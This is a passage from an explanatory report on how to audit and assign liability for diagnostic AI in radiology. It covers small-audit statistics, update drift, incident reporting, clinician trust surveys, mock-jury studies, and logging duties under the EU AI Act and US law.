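The registry records only the date of each analysis and accepts only final reports, so an investigator can't use it to establish whether the AI result arrived before the radiologist formed an opinion, or whether her draft differed from the final report. Because the software's results are compared with those same reports, a finding that both the software and the radiologist missed counts as agreement here too, however many hospitals take part.

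### No misses in 300 cases

Even a perfect audit of a few hundred cases leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose a hospital tests the software on n patients who definitely have the disease, and the software misses a share p of such patients in the long run. The chance that it misses none in the audit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect audit is the one for which this chance is 5%:

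(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, software that misses none of 300 cases could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, which would be excellent for most purposes.

An upper limit of 1% on missed cases is excellent only if all 300 patients in the audit had the disease. Suppose a hospital instead takes 300 screening mammograms that the software labelled "normal", follows the women until it is certain who had cancer, and finds that none did. By the rule of three, up to 1% of women with a "normal" label could still have cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in only about 0.6% of all the women screened, so the audit can't rule out that the label is useless.

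The table shows how often software of varying quality would pass this audit if 6.2 women in 1,000 had cancer and the software labelled 57% of examinations "normal", as in PRAIM.

| Share of cancers labelled "normal" | Cancers per 1,000 "normal" labels | Chance of no cancer in 300 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.1 | 72% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 44% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 19% |
| 57% (labels assigned at random) | 6.2 | 15% |

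Software that assigned labels at random would pass about one audit in seven, and software that missed a quarter of all cancers would pass almost half.

It is much more efficient to start with women who have cancer and look up how the software labelled their mammograms. But finding 300 cancers at screening would take about 48,000 examinations, more than most hospitals perform in several years, so hospitals would have to pool their data. They would also have to include interval cancers, which may be the ones the software is most likely to miss.

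In PRAIM, the software's miss rate could be much higher if interval cancers were counted. The software labelled only 1.6% of the cancers found at screening as "normal". *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from 2011 to 2016 in which German screening detected about 70% of cancers. If the same rate held in PRAIM, screening would have missed about 1,200 cancers in addition to the 2,881 it found. If the software had labelled half of those missed cancers "normal", its miss rate would be about 16%. That proportion is an assumption, though the same paper reports that Transpara, a different product, correctly classifies only about half of interval cancers.

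### Changes after an update

Some problems are visible without a reference diagnosis. In one case described by the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital updated the software of its mammography machines, and the share of women the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly 50%. The update had altered the contrast and processing of the images, though the AI was unchanged. Recalibrating the threshold solved the problem.

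In another of the College's cases, the vendor updated software that measures lung nodules. When the hospital ran both versions on the same scans, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. For the man with the 8 mm nodule, such an update could change when he has his next scan. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, but it gave the hospital a good reason to find out before relying on the new one.

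A hospital can monitor daily, at almost no cost, the share of scans that the software flags. This works well for detecting a surge of false alarms but poorly for missed cancers. Suppose the software flags 16% of mammograms and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. With 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, it would flag about three fewer women per 1,000, and the share would fall from 16.0% to 15.7%. Staff would probably take that for ordinary variation, although the software would be missing more than five times as many cancers as before.

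### Recalls and adverse-event reports

In Britain, the College tells departments to report adverse incidents involving AI to the medicines and devices regulator, including events that nearly caused an injury or that affected a patient's diagnosis. In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and individual clinicians may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database.

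A manufacturer may also recall a faulty device. For software, this usually means sending a correction or a warning while hospitals keep using the product. A recall is good evidence that the manufacturer or the FDA found a fault, but not that the fault harmed anyone. The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that tests its products thoroughly may find more faults than one that doesn't.

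Incident databases probably contain too few missed diagnoses relative to visible malfunctions. Staff notice the same day if the software crashes or flags half of all mammograms. But if both the software and the radiologist miss a nodule, the patient may learn of his cancer a year later at another hospital. Before anyone reports the error, his doctors would have to retrieve the old scan, see the nodule on it, discover that AI had analysed the scan and consider this worth reporting.

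Incident reports also don't usually show how many scans a tool analysed. Suppose a nodule detector is the subject of 4 reports of missed cancers one year and 12 the next, after an update. The update may have made the detector worse. But the error rate may not have changed, because hospitals could have used the detector on three times as many scans, or a news story about the first cases could have tripled the share of errors that people reported. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need the number of scans each version analysed and an estimate of how many errors go unreported.

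If incident reports give only a product name, an analyst can't sort them by software version. The date helps little when hospitals install updates at different times. The manufacturer may be able to work out the version from its own records, but then the evidence about the product depends on the company that sells it.

Even an incident report that includes the exact AI version may not show whether the AI caused the error. "AI missed nodule" could mean that the model gave the nodule a low score, that the orchestrator sent the wrong images, that the run failed, or that the software marked the nodule and the radiologist rejected the mark. An audit log could show which of these happened, but a short incident report usually can't.

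A hypothetical case in the College's guidance shows how complicated the cause of an incident can be. A child with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan at a hospital whose triage software is approved only for adults. The software doesn't move the scan up the reading queue. The radiographer notices the bleeding but doesn't alert anyone, because she assumes the software will, and the diagnosis comes hours late. The software worked as specified, and retraining it would not have addressed the cause, yet the delay would probably not have happened without it. The hospital keeps the software for adults and moves all children's head scans to the top of the queue.

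### What each kind of evidence can detect

| Evidence | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better or worse on average | Rare faults, later versions, who was harmed |
| Usage records and registries | Changes over time, how clinicians respond to the software | Errors that the software and the clinician share |
| Incident reports and recalls | Rare or unexpected faults, sometimes from a single case | How often errors happen, harm that nobody notices |

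Of clinical trials, routine use and incident reports, only trials can reliably show whether AI benefits patients, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. But a fault that affected one examination in 20,000 would have occurred only two or three times among the roughly 53,000 women in the MASAI trial's AI group, too rarely to affect the results. An incident report could reveal the same fault after one occurrence, if somebody recognised it.

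Usage records are most useful for showing how people work with the software. PRAIM's records showed that radiologists were choosing their viewer according to the AI label, which the study's designers had not expected. But without random assignment, the researchers needed an elaborate statistical correction to estimate AI's contribution.

If both the software and the radiologist missed the man's 8 mm nodule, a trial would count his cancer but couldn't show whether AI had caused the miss. A registry would record his scan as a case in which the software and the radiologist agreed. Somebody would file an incident report only if they connected his later diagnosis with the old scan, and the report could explain the error only if the hospital had kept the scan, the model version and the log.

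## Surveys, mock-jury studies and legal duties

A hospital might keep the records needed to explain a missed nodule because its clinicians want them, because they would help in court, or because the law requires them. None of these reasons is strong yet. Clinicians mostly ask for proof that the software is accurate, a stored AI result can hurt a radiologist's defence as well as help it, and the laws now in force require only part of the record.

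### What clinicians say would make them trust AI

Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of AI in radiology*, surveyed German doctors who refer patients to radiologists. They invited 453 and analysed answers from 169 (37%). When asked what would influence their trust in diagnostic AI, 56.3% chose transparency, 25.0% clear rules on liability and 11.7% data protection audits.

The survey option "transparency" covered both an explanation of how the model works and disclosure of its training data. A heat map might satisfy the first and a model card the second, so the answer doesn't show which a hospital should provide. The reported options also didn't include accuracy on local patients, which ranked first in a much smaller survey in Singapore.

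Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 radiologists from one department for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*. All 17 answered, and each had read at least 500 mammograms with AI. Their average confidence was 9.3 out of 10 in software tested on local data, but 5.8 in software backed by the vendor's own analyses. Thirteen of the 17 were still in training, and the answers date from 2023 and early 2024. Radiologists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* set similar conditions, including assessment by an independent body, but also worried that such a body might be corrupt.

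A survey of radiologists who already used a product had less encouraging results. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports answers from 65 American radiologists with access to software that detects bleeding in the brain. Its account of the methods gives no response rate.

| Statement | Agreed |
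|---|---:|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| I look less thoroughly after a negative AI result | 6.2% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |

Several radiologists said that the software's results sometimes arrived late. One feared that the software "could potentially 'frame' me". The worry is reasonable if a mark can appear in the archive after the radiologist has signed her report, because a lawyer who later finds both may assume that she saw the mark.

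Concern about liability varies greatly between groups of clinicians. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which between 12% and 85% of respondents worried about accountability for misdiagnoses by AI. The concern may also fade with use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, British radiologists were wary of disagreeing with chest X-ray software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it.

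### Why stated trust is weak evidence of behaviour

Only four of the 65 American radiologists said they looked less thoroughly after a negative AI result. But when experienced readers in the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment used the software, they found far fewer of the cancers it missed than when they read without it. Some radiologists may not notice that they are looking less thoroughly, and others may not want to admit it.

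Only two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, but in Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts that challenged their decisions. The two products differ, and the American radiologists had good reason to distrust software that raised so many false alarms. Still, a radiologist may reconsider a decision because of an alert without thinking of that as trusting the AI.

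In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

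They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how far they followed the labels.

The experiment included only 105 physicians, so it could have missed a modest relationship. It also concerned treatment, and the physicians at first had only the label to go on, whereas a radiologist has the scan. But it shows that asking clinicians how much they trust AI can be a poor way to find out who will follow its mistakes. Surveys are better at predicting which products clinicians will agree to use.

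### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

Radiologists' fear of overriding AI has some support from research on jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomized study by Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists received false labels. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found what the radiologist missed, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

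| What jurors read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the bleed, jurors were much more likely to blame her than when she had worked without AI. When the AI had also missed it, they seemed slightly less likely to blame her, but the difference of about six points could easily be due to chance with this many jurors.

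The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of negative AI results that are wrong. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 people who had a chest CT, 5 of the software's 860 negative results were wrong, a rate of 0.6%. Bernstein thinks error rates help radiologists because jurors otherwise assume that AI is perfect. That explanation works well for a radiologist who contradicted the AI. For one who agreed with it, a low false omission rate might instead help by suggesting that a bleed missed by such reliable software was hard to see.

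A radiologist who dismissed a correct mark would need a different figure, the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive results that are wrong. In the same hypothetical group, 95 of 140 positive results (68%) were false. Jurors who knew this might understand why she had not acted on every mark. According to Bernstein, people who know that AI makes errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

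### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. It gave 282 mock jurors a similar case, in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had missed it. Of the jurors told that she read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those told that she read it first without AI and then again with the result.

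Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once. The increase calculated from the figures is about 41%, which is still large. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

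The second reading did not help the patient in this case, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. In Pesapane's experiment with breast radiologists, reading first also gave little protection against wrong AI advice. A hospital that adopts this workflow may therefore reduce its legal risk considerably without making diagnoses much safer. It would also need to record the first reading so that the radiologist could prove she had done it.

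### Jurors in America and experts in Germany

American juries often decide malpractice cases after hearing rival experts, whereas German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated how reasonable her doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice.

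American laypeople rated a doctor who gave the non-standard dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended that dose (5.16) than if it had recommended the standard one (4.74). German physicians also rated the doctor who followed the AI significantly more reasonable, but German laypeople rated the two about the same. Following AI advice therefore seems to provide some legal protection, even when physicians judge the doctor's conduct.

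These cases concerned a choice of treatment, on which doctors can reasonably disagree. A scan either shows a brain bleed or it doesn't, so the results may not carry over to diagnosis.

All these participants read a short description, which is very different from listening to opposing experts for a week and then deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, but lawyers settle according to what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can still affect those cases.

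### A stored result as evidence for either side

If the archive showed that the software had marked the 8 mm nodule, the man's lawyer would have powerful evidence against the radiologist. If it showed that the software had missed the nodule too, her lawyer would want the jury to know. She can't tell in advance which record she will need, but she can always reduce her risk by agreeing with the software's marks.

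Suppose the radiologist uses her own judgement on the 140 positive results in the hypothetical group and dismisses 63, of which 60 are false alarms and 3 are cancers. Sixty healthy people avoid further tests, but she gets no thanks from them. The three patients with cancer could sue, with the AI's mark as evidence. If she followed all 140 marks, she would avoid those lawsuits but send the 60 healthy people for unnecessary tests. Penn State quotes Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, warning that patients bear the burden of this caution.

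The chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gave a small hint of such pressure when radiologists believed the AI's results would stay on file. Doctors can also protect themselves by using AI only to confirm what they have already concluded, a habit that *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* attributes to the lack of adequate legislation. They would then lose the AI's help in cases where they are wrong and it is right.

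A hospital might be tempted to delete AI results for the same reason, but *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently in the PACS. Deleting them on a routine schedule is often lawful, but American courts can penalise a hospital that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

Deleting the software's results would also remove evidence that could help the radiologist. The hospital can calculate the software's local false discovery rate only if it keeps the marks and the eventual diagnoses. A log can also show that the radiologist read the scan before the mark appeared, or that the mark arrived after she signed the report. Keeping results is fairer to radiologists if the hospital also keeps the diagnoses and the timing, because the marks alone would mostly help the plaintiff.

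### European duties from 2028

The EU's AI Act will require most diagnostic AI to keep logs, under its rules for high-risk systems. The Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, and if it needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs such an assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The high-risk rules for these devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026.

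Five articles matter most for the man's nodule:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can detect risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias.
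- Article 19 requires the manufacturer to keep the logs it controls.
- Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls.

Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A similar list for diagnostic AI would have given investigators several of the facts they need. Because there is none, a manufacturer could argue that its log meets the requirement even if it omits the radiologist's verdict.

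Manufacturers and hospitals must keep their logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is too short for cancer detection, since a missed tumour may take a year or more to cause symptoms. A patient's lawyer could argue that "suited to the purpose" means several years, but a hospital that deleted its logs after seven months would have a defence.

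Regulators can demand the logs, but patients have weaker rights. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers only the separately listed uses, not medical devices as such. Data protection law gives patients access to their personal data, which may include log entries about their scans. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can generally learn when and why somebody consulted their data, but not which employee did so.

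The requirements could still become weaker for medical devices. The Omnibus limits some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and Mondaq reports that the European Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. Until then, manufacturers can't be sure how much of Article 12 will apply to them. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly, so an older nodule detector could remain exempt from the logging rules well after 2028.

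A separate proposal from December 2025 would amend the Medical Device Regulation. It would lower the risk class of some software and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to the medical technology chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Software that no longer needed an outside assessment would no longer be high-risk on that basis.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help patients sooner. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records, though the directive doesn't specify which ones.

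### American duties now in force

The United States has no equivalent of Article 12. Its main logging duty comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Hospitals, and vendors that handle patient data for them, must have ways to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. The rule doesn't list the events to record or set a retention period for logs. It requires organisations to keep certain written policies and records of required actions for six years, and many apply the same period to their logs as a precaution.

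Legal requirements for audit logs are meant to protect patient data, so a compliant log may show who opened a patient's scan without showing what the AI found. Patients have a right to see the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, but this right normally doesn't cover audit logs. A lawyer can request the logs once a lawsuit begins, and New York courts have ordered hospitals to hand them over in malpractice cases.

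FDA rules apply mainly to manufacturers. Federal law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and supply a software bill of materials. FDA guidance, which is not binding, also recommends that devices record security events, such as failed logins and software changes. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data and its performance, and plan how to monitor it after sale. Neither guidance document requires hospitals to keep a record of each AI result.

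In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software that falls outside device regulation. By law, such software must let the clinician it advises independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images. A nodule detector is therefore still a device, even if a radiologist can easily check its marks. A program that takes her written finding of an 8 mm nodule and recommends a follow-up interval from a published guideline might be exempt, in which case its manufacturer wouldn't have to keep FDA device records for it.

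A final federal rule on health-record software removes the model-transparency requirement from 28 December 2026 and also ends a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, Legal 500 reports. The American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep the transparency requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

The final rule did keep the certification requirement for audit reports, along with all the other privacy and security requirements. The original proposal would have removed it, according to EIN Presswire's *ATSP/ONC proposes deregulatory actions, withdraws HTI-2 proposals*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers of predictive tools may still have transparency duties under contracts, FDA rules or anti-discrimination laws. More changes may follow, since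 the government could propose its next rule before the end of the year, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

| Rule | Who must do what | Minimum retention | Who can see the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Manufacturer builds in automatic logging | See Articles 19 and 26 | See Articles 19 and 26 |
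| AI Act, Article 13 | Manufacturer writes instructions on accuracy, limits and logs | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation | Hospitals and regulators |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer designs for human oversight | No record of each review required | Not applicable |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Manufacturer keeps the logs it controls | Six months | Regulators on request |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital keeps the logs it controls | Six months | Regulators, and patients in part through data protection law |
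| HIPAA audit controls | Hospital and its vendors record system activity | None for logs, six years for required documentation | Federal health department, and lawyers through the courts |
| FDA cybersecurity rules | Manufacturer lists software components and plans for security flaws | None for hospital logs | FDA, and hospitals if the manufacturer shares the list |
| FDA adverse-event rules | Manufacturer keeps files on reported events | Two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | FDA inspectors |
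| Health-record certification | Developer provides software that can produce audit reports | None | Hospitals |

### One missed nodule in court

Suppose the man had his CT in an American hospital in March 2026, learned a year later that he had cancer, and hired a lawyer. His lawyer would want answers to the four questions about the AI result. The table compares the records the law guarantees him in the US with those he could expect in the EU if the scan had taken place there in March 2029, using software fully subject to the AI Act.

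| Question | United States, scan in 2026 | EU, scan in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scan authentic? | Partly | Partly |
| Which model version ran? | No | Perhaps, for six months |
| Was the finding correct? | Mostly | Mostly |
| What did the clinician do with it? | Partly | Partly, perhaps more for six months |

The lawyer could usually obtain the scan. American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must keep radiology scans and reports for at least five years, and Germany generally requires patient records to be kept for ten. But neither HIPAA nor the AI Act requires scanners to digitally sign their images, so he would have to rely on access records and other circumstantial evidence to show that nobody had altered the scan.

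An independent radiologist could reread the scan, and a biopsy would confirm the cancer. This evidence would probably show whether the nodule was visible in March. To show what the software found, the hospital would need to have kept its output.

The signed report would show that the radiologist recommended no follow-up, and the access log would probably show when she opened the scan. The lawyer could not tell from these records whether the software had marked the nodule, whether the mark appeared on the radiologist's screen or whether she rejected it. In the EU, the AI system's log might contain some of this information, but the hospital could have deleted it six months before the man learned he had cancer.

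The required records are therefore much more useful for proving that the radiologist missed something visible than for showing whether the software contributed. If a faulty update caused the software to give the nodule a low score, the patient and the radiologist might both be unable to prove it. The lawyer would have a much stronger case against the radiologist than against the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer was more at fault. If the hospital had voluntarily kept a full log, the lawyer could request it and might be able to answer all four questions.

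### Whether human review protects patients or shifts blame

Both the AI Act and the American exemption for decision support depend on a clinician who can check the software. The case for this is strong when the clinician has information that the software lacks. She may know that a shadow is a scar from an old operation, have last year's scan for comparison, or notice that an image contains a false label. Radiologists in the PRAIM study did not follow the software's alerts automatically. A clinician can also answer a patient's questions and stop using a product that has begun to fail.

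Critics reply that human review can leave clinicians responsible for errors they have little chance of catching. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Reader experiments partly support this criticism, since they found that clinicians often follow wrong advice. Traditional legal doctrine also places liability on clinicians, and opaque software makes it hard to prove what caused an error, according to the systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. An older article on Britain and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable.

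Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

Both sides can be right, depending on the clinician's working conditions. A radiologist's review is a real safeguard if she has enough time, can see earlier scans and faces no penalty for disagreeing. But if the hospital has doubled her workload because it expects the software to find the cancers, her signature mostly serves to make her legally liable. Article 14 requires that she be able to stay aware of automation bias, but this does little to change the problem, since physicians trained to evaluate AI critically still followed wrong advice in Qazi's trial.

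A hospital can measure how often radiologists catch the software's errors, for example by showing them old scans with the software's marks hidden. If they rarely catch the errors, the hospital shouldn't present their review to regulators or patients as protection. It would also be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The manufacturer controls the model and its updates, the hospital usually controls the alert threshold and the workload, and the radiologist controls only her own reading. A court can divide responsibility this way only if the records show which of the three made the mistake.
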